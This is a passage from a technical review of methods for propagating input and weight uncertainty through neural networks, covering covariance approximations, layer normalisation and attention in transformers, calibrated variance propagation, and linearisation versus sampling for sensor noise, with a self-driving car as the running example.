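The rule for linear layers adds the variances of a unit's inputs as if the inputs were independent. They were independent in the two-layer example because the hidden units had exact inputs and shared no weights. In a deeper network, all the units in a layer receive the same uncertain values from the layer below, so their outputs tend to rise and fall together. For example, if two independent inputs each have a variance of 1, the outputs of a unit with weights 1 and 1 and a unit with weights 1 and 0.5 have a correlation of 0.95.

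### Errors of the diagonal approximation

Suppose a unit has fixed weights $w_i$, and its inputs have variances $v_i$ and covariances $c_{ij}$. The unit's variance is

$$\sum_i w_i^2 v_i + \sum_{i \neq j} w_i w_j c_{ij}.$$

The diagonal approximation keeps only the left-hand sum. If two inputs are identical and each has a variance of 1, their covariance is also 1, and the approximation goes wrong in both directions:

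| The next unit computes | True variance | Diagonal estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of the two inputs | 4 | 2 |
| The difference between them | 0 | 2 |

No single correction factor repairs both rows. Doubling the estimate fixes the sum but makes the difference worse.

Now suppose that every layer has two units, each of which averages the two units below. If the first two units are identical, so are the two in every later layer, and the true variance $v$ never changes. The approximation computes $v/4 + v/4 = v/2$, halving the variance at each layer. After ten layers, the estimated variance is 1/1024 of its true value, and the estimated standard deviation is 1/32 of its true value. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) gives a version with a single wide layer, where averaging m identical copies makes the estimated variance m times too small.

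Real layers are less extreme, but even small errors compound across layers. A rule that captures 90% of the variance at each layer captures 28% of it after 12 layers and 0.5% after 50.

Uncertain weights make the problem milder, because each layer then adds new variance that the diagonal rule handles correctly. Suppose the input to the averaging network is exact, and each unit's own weights add an independent variance of 1. After ten layers the true variance is 5.5 and the estimate is 2.0. The estimate is still seriously low, but it is about 36% of the true variance rather than 1/1024. The diagonal approximation should therefore be less accurate for sensor noise, which all the units inherit from the same image, than for uncertainty in the weights.

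An experiment on sensor noise also suggests that correlations matter. Daruna, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Propagation through Trained Deep Neural Networks Using Factor Graphs*, added noise to handwritten digits and measured how far each method's output distribution was from the one obtained by sampling, with 0 meaning a perfect match. At low noise on a four-layer network, Gast and Roth's variance-only method scored 5.5, while linearisation with all covariances scored 0.00009. The gap probably overstates the effect of correlations, because the variance-only method needs its own specially trained network, so the two scores come from networks with different weights.

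### Keeping all the correlations

The alternative is to carry a full covariance matrix $\Sigma$, with the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. A linear layer with fixed weights $W$ turns it into $W \Sigma W^{\top}$. For the two identical units, every entry of $\Sigma$ is 1, and this formula gives the correct variances of 4 for the sum and 0 for the difference.

The harder step is the nonlinear one, which needs the covariance between two units after both have passed through a ReLU. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, derive it as a series. If the inputs to units i and j are Gaussian with means $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$, standard deviations $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$, and correlation $\rho$, the covariance of their outputs is

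$$\sum_{k \ge 1} \frac{(\rho\,\sigma_i\sigma_j)^k}{k!}\; M_i^{(k)}\, M_j^{(k)},$$

where $M_i^{(k)}$ is the k-th derivative of unit i's mean output with respect to $\mu_i$. The formula needs only these derivatives, so it works for many activation functions. For a ReLU, the first term is

$$\rho\,\sigma_i\sigma_j\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right),$$

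which is the covariance of the inputs multiplied by each unit's probability of being on. With means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The second term adds 0.020, the third is zero and the fourth adds 0.0004, for a total of 0.1453. The exact value is also 0.1453.

Wright and colleagues found that, with four terms, the error was at most 0.0004 over a wide range of means with the same variances and correlation. The approximation Wu and colleagues had used in their full-covariance version was off by up to 0.116.

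They then tested whole networks with fixed weights and noisy inputs, using 75,000 samples as the reference. In random networks with four and eight layers, the sampled variance averaged 0.7% to 1.6% higher than the propagated one. In a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, the average difference was below 1% for all ten logits. These networks are small, and the team replaced the pooling layers with convolutions that the method could handle. Even so, the results suggest that treating each layer's inputs as Gaussian causes little error as long as the method keeps the correlations.

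Better covariances made much less difference when Wright and colleagues used them to train Bayesian networks with one hidden layer. On the Boston house-price data, the test log-likelihood was −2.31 with their rule and −2.33 with the older approximation. Kuang and Lin explain that such comparisons reveal little about a propagation formula's accuracy because training can compensate for its errors. If a formula doubled every variance, training could learn weights with half the variance, and the predictions would still fit the data. A fairer test is to train the network by sampling, then compare the propagated predictions with those from many samples of the same weights.

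The main obstacle is the computation and memory that covariances require. A layer with n units has $n^2$ covariances, and multiplying the matrices takes on the order of $n^3$ operations, as much as n sampled passes. Suppose a layer in the car's network produces 64 feature maps of 100 by 100 values, or 640,000 values in total. It has about 410 billion covariances, which would fill 1.6 terabytes at four bytes each. Daruna and colleagues tried to model every layer of ResNet18, a fairly small image network, at once and found the computation prohibitive. They instead used a model that links the input directly to a single chosen layer.

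### Residual connections

Most deep networks now include residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so that $y = x + h(x)$. The variance of the result is

$$\text{Var}(x) + \text{Var}(h(x)) + 2\,\text{Cov}(x, h(x)).$$

The usual shortcut drops the covariance, even though $h(x)$ is computed from $x$. If $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and $h$ is a ReLU, its output has variance 0.341. The covariance is the variance of $x$ multiplied by the probability that the unit is on, which is 0.5. The true variance is 1 + 0.341 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.341, whereas the shortcut gives 1.341. If the layer subtracts the ReLU instead of adding it, the true variance is 0.341, but the shortcut still gives 1.341.

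A vision transformer of the standard "Base" size has 12 blocks with two residual connections each. Suppose each connection adds a tenth of its input, so $h(x) = 0.1x$. The true variance grows by a factor of 1.21 each time, and after 24 connections it is 97 times the original. The shortcut uses a factor of 1.01 and ends at 1.27. If each connection subtracts a tenth, the true variance falls to 0.6% of the original, and the shortcut again gives 1.27. (A real transformer also normalises values between these steps, which limits the growth.)

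Kuang and Lin give exact means and covariances for a layer of the form $\sigma(Ax+b) + Cx + d$, where $x$ is the input, $\sigma$ is the activation function, and $A$, $b$, $C$ and $d$ are fixed weights and biases. Their formulas include the covariance between the activation and the part that bypasses it, and they cover ReLU and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers. If a connection skips several layers, the program must carry the original input alongside the hidden values to track their covariance. When the two have the same size, this doubles the width and makes the covariance matrix four times as large.

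"Exact" here refers to one layer with a Gaussian input, so later layers can still introduce errors. In one of Kuang and Lin's examples, a hidden unit is always either 0 or 2, and the next unit never switches on because it needs an input above 3. Moment matching replaces the hidden unit with a Gaussian of mean 1 and variance 1, which exceeds 3 with a probability of 2.3%. If the next unit outputs 100 when on, the method predicts a mean of 2.3 and a standard deviation of 15 for its output, which is actually always zero.

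Such errors shrink quickly when the uncertainty is small. For smooth activation functions, Kuang and Lin prove that the error of moment matching falls at least as fast as the fourth power of the input's standard deviation, while the error of linearisation generally falls with the square. Halving the standard deviation divides the first error by about 16 and the second by about 4. They compared methods on 36 random networks. When the input variance was large, the median Kullback-Leibler divergence from the best-fitting Gaussian was about 340 times higher for linearisation than for their method. They tested no large networks, and their formulas do not cover the softmax inside a transformer's attention layers.

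### Layer normalisation

A vision transformer splits an image into patches and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. The standard model uses 196 tokens of 768 numbers each. Wieczorek and colleagues estimate that keeping the covariances within each token would multiply the memory for activations by about 1,000, and that also keeping those between tokens would multiply it by about 100,000. Methods for transformers therefore use the diagonal approximation and try to limit the error it introduces.

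Layer normalisation takes the D numbers in a token, subtracts their average $m(x)$ and divides by their standard deviation:

$$y = \frac{x - m(x)}{\sqrt{s^2(x) + \epsilon}} \circ \gamma + \beta$$

Here $s^2(x)$ is the variance across the numbers in the token, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. If the input is uncertain, the divisor is too, and the operation is no longer linear.

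Li, Klasson and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning*, treat layer normalisation as linear, which in practice means computing the divisor from the average values $\mu_x$ alone. Calibrated Variance Propagation (CVP), the method that Wieczorek and colleagues proposed in June 2026, uses the expected value of $s^2$ instead:

$$s^2(\mu_x) + \frac{D-1}{D}\,\bar{v},$$

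where $\bar{v}$ is the average uncertainty of the D numbers, expressed as a variance. Uncertain numbers are on average more spread out than their means, and the added term accounts for this.

For example, suppose that the means in a long token have a variance of 1 across the token, and each number also has an uncertainty of variance 3. Before $\gamma$ and $\beta$ apply, the two rules give:

| | Divisor | Average squared mean | Average variance | Total |
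|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisor from the means alone | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Divisor from the expected $s^2$ | 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

Normalisation forces the average squared output to be 1, so the total must be 1, and only the CVP rule satisfies this. The simpler rule makes the variance four times too large. (One passage in the paper says that linearisation understates the variance, but a figure caption says it overstates it, and this calculation supports the caption.)

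The CVP rule also halves the means. A token with a lot of uncertainty therefore sends a weaker signal to the next layer, as it would on average if the network sampled its weights. On synthetic inputs, the rule's means and variances closely matched those from 4,000 samples. On activations from trained transformers, its means and variances were closer to the sampled values than the simpler rule's were for every model tested.

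### Attention

An attention layer updates each token with information from the others. The layer multiplies every token by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then multiplies each query by each key to get a score, and softmax turns each query's scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The output for a token is the weighted average of all the values, using that token's attention weights.

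The attention scores are the main difficulty because the queries and keys multiplied to produce them come from the same uncertain tokens. If a query and a key both equal the same Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1, their product has mean 1 and variance 2, but a rule that assumes independence gives mean 0 and variance 1. The softmax then makes each attention weight depend on all the scores for a token, and these weights multiply values that are also uncertain.

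Li and colleagues avoid the problem by computing the attention weights from the mean queries and keys and treating those weights as exact. The output then has mean $A\mu_V$ and variance $(A \circ A)\,v_V$, where $A$ is the matrix of attention weights and $\mu_V$ and $v_V$ are the means and variances of the values. CVP uses the same rule.

This removes any uncertainty about which tokens matter. Suppose one patch has a value of 0 and another a value of 10, both known exactly. In the car example, these might be the carriage and the road beside it. Half the plausible weight settings put all the attention on the first patch, and the other half put it all on the second, so the true output is either 0 or 10, with a variance of 25. If the average scores are equal, the rule gives each patch a weight of 0.5 and returns 5 with a variance of zero.

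The variance rule has the same weakness as the averaging network. All tokens pass through the same uncertain value matrix, so similar tokens have similar errors. If attention averages 196 identical tokens equally, the true variance does not fall, but the rule divides it by 196.

### Streamlining and Calibrated Variance Propagation

Wieczorek and colleagues use Li and colleagues' method, which they call Streamlining, as their main point of comparison. Streamlining applies the delta rule to every activation function, so uncertainty doesn't affect the means it computes. It then multiplies the output variance by a single factor chosen on validation data.

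Li and colleagues tested Streamlining on vision transformers and on GPT-2, an early language model. Only parts of the last two blocks of the vision transformers and the last four of GPT-2 had uncertain weights, so the variance passed through few layers. On CIFAR-100 with a variational posterior, Streamlining matched the accuracy of 50 samples with about half the calibration error (ECE), 0.023 against 0.047. However, Li and colleagues describe fitting the factor only for their own method. The factor has a similar effect to temperature scaling, so some or all of the improvement in calibration may come from it.

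The language results were mixed, although the paper claims systematic improvements over sampling. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, accuracy was 66.5% with sampling but 41.6% with the paper's method, below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

CVP makes three changes. It uses the exact mean and variance for each activation function, applies the normalisation rule above, and multiplies the variance by a fitted factor before selected key activation and normalisation layers, with a separate factor for each. Wieczorek and colleagues fit all the factors together by minimising the NLL on held-out data and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

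They compared the methods on six tasks in image classification and visual question answering, using networks with a Gaussian posterior over the weights, learned with the variational training method IVON. The table gives averages over the tasks, with times relative to one sampled pass.

| Method | Time | Accuracy | Coverage at 0.5% risk | Coverage at 1% risk | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average weights, temperature scaling | 0.9× | 78.4% | 14.9% | 25.9% | 3.0% |
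| Two samples | 2.0× | 77.6% | 16.7% | 25.7% | 2.8% |
| Four samples | 4.0× | 78.1% | 18.6% | 27.4% | 2.2% |
| Streamlining | 2.2× | 78.4% | 15.2% | 25.5% | 3.1% |
| CVP | 2.3× | 78.8% | 19.8% | 29.2% | 2.1% |

Streamlining gives nearly the same results as temperature scaling, which takes less than half the time. Wieczorek and colleagues argue that a single factor cannot improve coverage because it leaves the order of the variances unchanged. The order of the confidences can still change a little, but this evidently made almost no difference in practice.

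The largest relative gains were on tasks where the network answers questions about images. In one of these, NLVR2, the network judges whether a sentence about a pair of photographs is true. At 0.5% risk, coverage rose from 8.2% with Streamlining to 14.6% with CVP, so a system allowed one wrong answer in 200 could answer almost twice as many questions. These figures average five training runs, with standard errors of 2.2 and 2.6 percentage points, so the size of the gain is quite uncertain. The average over all six tasks is stronger evidence, because it rose from 15.2% to 19.8% with standard errors of only about half a point.

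CVP took between 2.2 and 2.9 times as long as one sampled pass. The slowest network, ResNet-50, would narrowly miss the car's deadline.

### Which changes matter

Wieczorek and colleagues also removed each component in turn. (The averages for the complete methods differ slightly from those in the main comparison.)

| Version | Coverage at 0.5% risk | Coverage at 1% risk | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete CVP | 19.1% | 28.7% | 2.2% |
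| Streamlining's normalisation rule | 16.3% | 26.0% | 2.1% |
| Delta rule for activations | 17.4% | 28.2% | 3.5% |
| One factor at the output | 16.6% | 26.4% | 2.2% |
| No factors | 17.2% | 27.3% | 4.1% |
| Streamlining | 15.4% | 25.7% | 2.8% |
| Streamlining with a factor per layer | 15.6% | 26.8% | 2.9% |

The normalisation rule and the factors inside the network matter most for coverage. A single factor at the output corrects the average calibration but doesn't improve coverage over having no factors. Adding factors throughout the network also barely helps Streamlining, probably because its means don't respond to the variance.

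The ablation may help explain Li and colleagues' apparently contradictory finding that the delta rule beat exact moments on four small image datasets, with accuracy of 97.6% against 94.9% on handwritten digits. They used a diagonal Laplace approximation for the weights. If its variances were too large, exact moments would shift the means too far and worsen the predictions, while the delta rule would leave the means unchanged. CVP's factors can shrink the variances before they affect the means. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it suggests that an engineer who adopts the exact rules should also fit the factors.

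The fitted values give some idea of how inaccurate the unscaled variances are. The factor at the logits was above 100 on NLVR2 and below 0.1 on another task with the same type of transformer. Because the factors are fitted to the correct answers rather than to the results of sampling, they compensate for a posterior that is too wide or too narrow as well as for errors in propagation.

This correction also explains how CVP can outperform sampling, the method it was designed to replace. The sampled predictions were not corrected this way, so part of CVP's advantage comes from the calibration data. An engineer can separate the effect of calibration from that of propagation offline, by comparing the propagated variances with those from several hundred samples of the same weights.

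### More samples than four

Four samples are a weak standard, but the comparison tables for CVP include no results for larger numbers. The change from two samples to four still allows a rough estimate of how far four samples fall short of unlimited sampling. If this shortfall halves whenever the number of samples doubles, the shortfall at four samples equals the improvement from two to four.

| | Two samples | Four samples | Estimated limit | CVP |
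|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage at 0.5% risk, six tasks | 16.7% | 18.6% | 20.5% | 19.8% |
| Coverage at 1% risk, six tasks | 25.7% | 27.4% | 29.1% | 29.2% |
| ECE, six tasks | 2.8% | 2.2% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Coverage at 0.5% risk, NLVR2 | 10.7% | 14.0% | 17.3% | 14.6% |

By this estimate, CVP roughly matches unlimited sampling in average coverage and is somewhat worse calibrated. The estimate depends on an assumption about the shortfall and on noisy figures, particularly for NLVR2, so it can't replace a measurement with 30 or 50 samples. This uncertainty doesn't change the conclusion for the car, because its deadline allows at most two passes and CVP clearly beats two samples.

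### Unfamiliar inputs, text and memory

None of these results shows that CVP would recognise a carriage as unfamiliar. Wieczorek and colleagues leave out-of-distribution detection to future work. Li and colleagues ran a small test of Streamlining, where a transformer trained on CIFAR-10 produced clearly higher entropy on house numbers than on familiar images. However, earlier experiments showed that house numbers are an easy case.

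The factors could be a particular weakness under shift. They correct the average error on familiar images, but the error depends on how the units are correlated, which can change with the input. In the example of the two identical units, if familiar images mainly involved the sum, fitting would choose a factor of 2 and correct the estimated variance from 2 to 4. If foggy images mainly involved the difference, the same factor would still raise the estimate to 4, although the true variance would be 0. If familiar images instead mainly involved the difference and foggy images the sum, the fitted factor would remove almost all the variance, and the network would be overconfident in fog. Temperature scaling has this problem with one fitted number, and CVP has one for each of many layers.

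A useful test would fit the factors on clear images, freeze them, and compare CVP with many samples at each severity of fog and on images of new objects. The comparison would show whether the propagation had failed, and the labels on the foggy images would show whether the posterior had failed.

The method is also untested on text generation. Wieczorek and colleagues evaluated it only on networks that process the whole input and give one answer. A language model generates one token at a time and takes each token back as input, so the method would need a way to carry uncertainty from one step to the next.

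The method has to store a variance for every weight and activation, which roughly doubles the memory needed for a pass. This is far less than full covariances require, but it could be too much for a network that already fills a small processor's memory. Wieczorek and colleagues suggest keeping some of the covariances, in blocks or in compressed form, which would improve accuracy but use more memory. They also suggest removing variances that contribute little, to save time.

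## Carrying sensor noise through a trained network

Engineers can measure a sensor's error, whereas a distribution over the weights is always an estimate. Suppose the car's engineer has a finished network that nobody will retrain and a camera whose datasheet lists its noise. The engineer wants to know how much typical camera noise could change the network's answer. If the network computes a function $f$ and the recorded input is $x$, the task is to find the mean and spread of $f(x+\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$.

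### Finding the input variance

The variance can come from a datasheet or from measurements. In two of their experiments, Loquercio and colleagues assumed a noise variance of 2 grey levels, which they considered typical of the cameras involved. Daruna and colleagues measured the noise for a network that tracks a robot's movement from an accelerometer and a gyroscope. They compared the sensors' readings with those of a motion-capture system accurate to 1 mm and used the covariance of the differences.

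The noise figure on a sensor's datasheet may not describe the noise that reaches the network. If the network expects pixel values between 0 and 1 instead of 0 and 255, the engineer must divide the variance by 255². Cameras amplify the signal in poor light, so a figure for bright scenes is too small at dusk. Software that resizes or smooths an image makes the errors of neighbouring pixels correlated. A constant offset, such as a rangefinder that always reads 20 cm too far, needs correcting rather than propagating because it isn't random noise.

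If the assumed variance is wrong, the output variance is wrong by about the same factor, at least for small noise. If the true variance is ten times the assumed one, the stated standard deviation is 3.2 times too small. A 95% interval then contains the right answer only 46% of the time if sensor noise is the only source of error.

Loquercio and colleagues tested this by adding noise of known variance to a steering network's input images, while keeping the variance assumed by their method fixed at 0.01. A higher log-likelihood is better.

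| Method | True variance 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout sampling alone | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Gast and Roth's propagation | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Kendall and Gal's learned variance, with dropout | 0.99 | 0.30 | −0.11 |
| Loquercio and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

They conclude that their method is robust to wrong noise estimates and handles growing noise better than the others. That holds at 0.1, but at 0.05 two of the three alternatives did better. The experiment also has no run with the correct variance at the higher noise levels, so it can't show how much of the harm came from the wrong estimate and how much from noisier images.

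### Sampling and the Jacobian

The simplest method is to add random noise to many copies of the input, run the network on each copy and measure the spread of the outputs. It works for any network and any kind of noise. With 100 copies, the estimated spread of a single output has an error of about 7%, regardless of the number of pixels. For the car, 100 passes take a second, so sampling is mainly useful offline, for checking faster methods.

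A faster method replaces the whole network by its tangent at the recorded input. The Jacobian J is the matrix of slopes, with one row per output and one column per input, and the output covariance is approximately

$$J\,\Sigma\,J^{\top}.$$

For one output and independent noise, this reduces to summing each pixel's noise variance times its squared slope. Suppose the predicted distance depends on 10,000 pixels, each with a slope of 0.01 metres per grey level and a noise variance of 2. The output variance is 10,000 × 0.0001 × 2 = 2, so the standard deviation is about 1.4 metres. If every block of four pixels shared a single error, perhaps because software had enlarged the image, the output variance would be 8.

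Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes slopes during training, gives one row of J per backward pass, so a network with one output needs one forward and one backward pass. Together these take roughly as long as the layer rules in the earlier sections. The Jacobian method has a large advantage over layer rules that ignore correlations, because it accounts for correlations without storing a covariance matrix for any hidden layer. For example, if two identical hidden units cancel in the next layer, their contributions to the slopes also cancel, so the method gets the variance of their difference right.

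The amount of computation rises with the number of outputs. In *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation*, Petersen, Mishra and colleagues (2024) put it at about as many network passes as there are inputs or outputs, whichever is fewer. For a ten-class image network, their implementation took 251 seconds per epoch, compared with 9.85 for the plain network. A network that predicts a depth for every pixel would need hundreds of thousands of backward passes.

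### A network with one kink

Consider a network with one input, the distance x in metres from a rangefinder, and one hidden unit. Its output is a braking command:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(20 - x)$$

The command is zero beyond 20 metres and rises by 1 for every metre below that. The rangefinder's error has a standard deviation of 1 metre.

At a reading of 20.5 metres, the command and its slope are both zero, so the Jacobian method gives a command of exactly 0 with no uncertainty. But there is a 31% chance that the true distance is below 20 metres, in which case the car should brake. The true standard deviation of the command is 0.41.

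The unscented transform does not use slopes. It runs the network at a few chosen points and computes a weighted mean and variance from the results. With d inputs there are 2d + 1 points, consisting of the reading itself and one point on either side of it for each input. For d = 1, a common choice places the outer points $\sqrt{3}$ standard deviations from the reading and gives them weights of 1/6 each, with 2/3 for the centre. For the reading of 20.5 metres, the points are 18.77, 20.5 and 22.23. The corresponding commands are 1.23, 0 and 0, which give a mean of 0.21 and a standard deviation of 0.46.

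*Estimating uncertainty from feed forward network based sensing* uses a third approach, quasilinear approximation from control engineering. It replaces the slope at the reading with the average slope over the noise. For a ReLU with Gaussian noise, the average slope is the probability that the unit is on, which is 0.31 here. The table gives the standard deviation of the command.

| Reading | True | Jacobian | Unscented transform | Average slope |
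|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21.8 m | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 20.5 m | 0.41 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 19.5 m | 0.74 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 17 m | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For a single unit, the Jacobian method is the delta rule, so it makes the same errors on either side of the kink. The unscented transform is much more accurate near the kink, but at 21.8 metres all three of its points lie beyond 20 metres, so it also gives no uncertainty.

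A real network has thousands of kinks, and most of them change the overall slope only slightly. *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models* (2025) reports that linearisation stays accurate even for large input perturbations in networks with leaky ReLUs, which keep a small slope on the negative side instead of going flat. *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (2026) reports that linearising such a network is exact as long as the noise doesn't push any unit across its kink. *Uncertainty Propagation in Deep Neural Network Using Active Subspace* (Ji, Ren and Law, 2019) found that the output of a small digit classifier was close to linear in the noise for most images, though the network's smooth activation function may have helped.

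Ji and colleagues used this near-linearity to save computation. They used 667 slope calculations per image to find the direction of noise that affected the output most, fitted a curve along it, and drew 50,000 samples from the curve instead of the network. The means and standard deviations closely matched those from 50,000 passes through the network. This is a good way to get a full output distribution offline, but it is far too slow to run in a car.

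### Why the unscented transform fails on images

The unscented transform suits small inputs. Six range readings need 13 passes through the network. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 inputs, and needs 6,145 passes. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels needs 301,057 passes, which would take the car's computer 50 minutes.

The points also become unrealistic. In the standard version, each outer point changes a single input by about $\sqrt{d}$ standard deviations. For the CIFAR-10 image, this means changing one colour value of one pixel by 55 standard deviations, whereas real noise changes every pixel a little. The engineer can move the points closer to the image, but then the centre point gets a huge negative weight, which can produce a negative variance. With points very close to the image, the transform gives almost the same answer as linearisation but takes thousands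 of times as much computation as one pass.

Daruna and colleagues compared it with linearisation. The table uses the same measure as their test on digits, the distance from the sampled output distribution, where 0 is a perfect match. The image network was ResNet18, and the robot network received 1,500 numbers from the motion sensor.

| Test | Unscented transform | Linearisation | Factor graph |
|---|---|---|---|
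| CIFAR-10, noise of 0.05 | 10.2 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| CIFAR-10, noise of 0.2 | 45.1 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Robot movement | 0.384 | 0.033 | 0.004 |

The right-hand column shows Daruna and colleagues' own method, which uses a factor graph. A factor graph is a diagram of uncertain quantities and the relations between them, and robots commonly use one to work out their position from many measurements. A solver finds the values that best satisfy all the relations at once and returns a covariance for each quantity. Daruna and colleagues connect one node for the network's output to four nodes for sampled versions of the input. The method therefore uses slopes at several nearby inputs instead of one, which probably explains why it does better when noise is large enough to move the input across many kinks. At the lowest noise level, its advantage over linearisation was not statistically significant.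 The existing software runs on ordinary processors but not on graphics chips, so the method is easier to recommend for a slow robot than for the car.

### Several bell curves, or one with heavy tails

At 20.5 metres the true distribution of the braking command has a spike at zero, with 69% of the probability, and a tail of positive values, so no single Gaussian resembles it. In *Input uncertainty propagation through trained neural networks*, Monchot, Coquelin and colleagues (2023) propagate a weighted mixture of Gaussians instead. Their algorithm splits a wide Gaussian into narrower ones, so that the network is nearly linear across each, and merges similar ones to limit computation. The Wasserstein distance, a measure of distance between distributions, controls the splitting. They prove that the estimated output distribution converges to the true one, and report highly accurate results with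 a reasonable amount of computation compared with sampling. The extra work is worthwhile if the planner would act differently on "probably 0, possibly 2" than on "about 0.2".

The effect of input noise on the output can be computed exactly for some networks. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) derives formulas for the output mean and variance of a ReLU network with one hidden layer and correlated Gaussian inputs. *Piecewise Linear Transformation* handles arbitrary input distributions by using the fact that a ReLU network is affine within each region of its input space. However, according to Petersen and colleagues, exact propagation takes time that grows exponentially with the number of hidden units.

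Petersen and colleagues justify using linearisation by proving that, for a single ReLU, it gives the best Gaussian approximation as measured by total variation, the share of probability that is in the wrong place. In the braking network at 20.5 metres, 69% of the probability is at exactly zero, so a spike at zero puts more probability in the right place than any bell curve. But total variation doesn't measure how far the other 31% is from zero, which a planner needs to know. Moment matching would be the better choice here because it preserves the variance.

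Their experiments suggest that correlations matter far more than the rule for the ReLU. They propagated noise through a network with four ReLU layers that classifies iris flowers. They then measured how much the resulting distribution overlapped with the one from a million samples, where 1 is a perfect overlap.

| Noise (standard deviation) | Linearisation with correlations | Wu and colleagues' full-covariance method | 100 samples | Linearisation without correlations | Moment matching without correlations |
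|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The differences were smaller on ResNet-18. At a noise of 0.01, the error in the predicted class probabilities was 0.001 for linearisation with correlations and 0.021 for moment matching without them. At a noise of 0.1, the error rose to 0.037 for linearisation and 0.044 for moment matching.

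Linearisation also works for noise that has no variance. Rangefinders occasionally return wild values from stray reflections, and a very heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution describes such errors better than a Gaussian does. Moment matching can't handle Cauchy noise because the distribution has no mean or variance. Linearisation can, because Cauchy distributions, like Gaussians, are stable, meaning that sums of independent draws keep the same shape. For independent inputs, each input's spread is multiplied by the network's slope with respect to that input. The output's spread is the square root of the sum of the squared products for Gaussian noise, and the sum of their absolute values for Cauchy noise. If a network averages 100 readings, each with a spread of 1, the output's spread is 0.1 for Gaussian noise but still 1 for Cauchy noise.

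The input noise can also be combined with a variance that the network predicts. When Petersen and colleagues added the two on eight regression datasets, their 95% intervals contained 94% to 95% of the true values. They reported only models whose intervals contained between 92.5% and 97.5% of the true values in validation data, so the result doesn't show that a datasheet variance alone would give correct intervals. Adding the two can also count noise twice, since a variance learned from noisy images already includes the effect of ordinary noise.

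### Adding dropout to sensor noise

Loquercio and colleagues combine sensor noise with uncertainty about the weights, and they do it for a network that somebody has already trained. They replace each layer with its moment-matching version, which they call assumed density filtering, and use the diagonal approximation. They then run this network T times with dropout switched on. Run t returns a mean $\mu_t$ and a variance $v_t$ due to sensor noise, and the total variance is

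$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl[v_t + (\mu_t - \bar{\mu})^2\Bigr],$$

where $\bar{\mu}$ is the average of the means. This is the formula for a deep ensemble, with the propagated sensor noise in place of each member's learned variance.

A network trained without dropout has no natural dropout rate. Loquercio and colleagues try 20 rates on the trained network, without retraining it, and keep the one with the lowest NLL on labelled data.

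They compared it with the same three alternatives as in the noise test, all of which require training the network in a particular way. One task was to predict a car's steering angle from a camera image, and another was to predict how an object in a video would move in the next frame. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Steering error | Steering NLL | Motion error (pixels) | Motion NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
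| Dropout sampling alone | 0.09 | −0.72 | 5.99 | 6.96 |
| Gast and Roth's propagation | 0.10 | −0.89 | 6.12 | 5.74 |
| Kendall and Gal's learned variance, with dropout | 0.11 | −1.1 | 6.79 | 5.28 |
| Loquercio and colleagues | 0.09 | −1.0 | 5.91 | 4.07 |

The improvement of up to 23% "in accuracy" claimed in the abstract is the fall in motion NLL from 5.28 to 4.07. The error in the predicted motion was only about 1% lower than with the next best method. A percentage change in NLL also means little in regression, because it depends on the units used to measure the motion. On steering, Kendall and Gal's method had the better NLL but less accurate predictions.

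The third task was classifying CIFAR-10 images. The method reached 94.0% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for Gast and Roth's method and 93.2% for dropout. Their NLLs, in the same order, were 2.65, 15.2 and 4.79. Assigning every class a probability of 10% would give an NLL of 2.30 on the usual scale, so these values are probably on a different scale, and only their order is informative. Kendall and Gal's method failed to train on this task.

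In the fourth experiment, a simulated quadrotor used a small network to correct a physics model of its flight. It did not apply the correction when the uncertainty exceeded five times its average on held-out data. This reduced the tracking error from 0.086 to 0.084 on a circular path and from 0.255 to 0.234 on a figure of eight. The gains are modest, but this is the only one of the four experiments in which the uncertainty affected a machine's behavior.

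All the sampling methods used 20 passes and ran at about 10 frames per second in Loquercio and colleagues' setup, so the car would travel 3 metres during each estimate. With only one or two passes available, the engineer can propagate the sensor noise but has to give up the dropout samples.

### Did earlier methods understate uncertainty?

Loquercio and colleagues claim that earlier methods are overconfident. For methods that include only one source of uncertainty, this follows from the formula, because the omitted term can't be negative.

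The argument doesn't show that the total is the right size. The diagonal approximation can make the sensor term much too small or too large, and the dropout term depends on the chosen rate. The argument also doesn't apply directly to Kendall and Gal's method, which has a term for each source. Loquercio and colleagues raise a different objection to that method, which is that it treats the two sources as independent.

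The experiments don't settle the matter because NLL is their only measure of the variances. A poor NLL can mean that the variance is too small, that it is too large, or that the prediction is wrong. Loquercio and colleagues also chose their dropout rate by minimising the NLL, so some of their advantage may come from that tuning. Counting how often the true steering angle fell within each method's 95% interval would have tested the claim directly.

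### A small variance on a strange input

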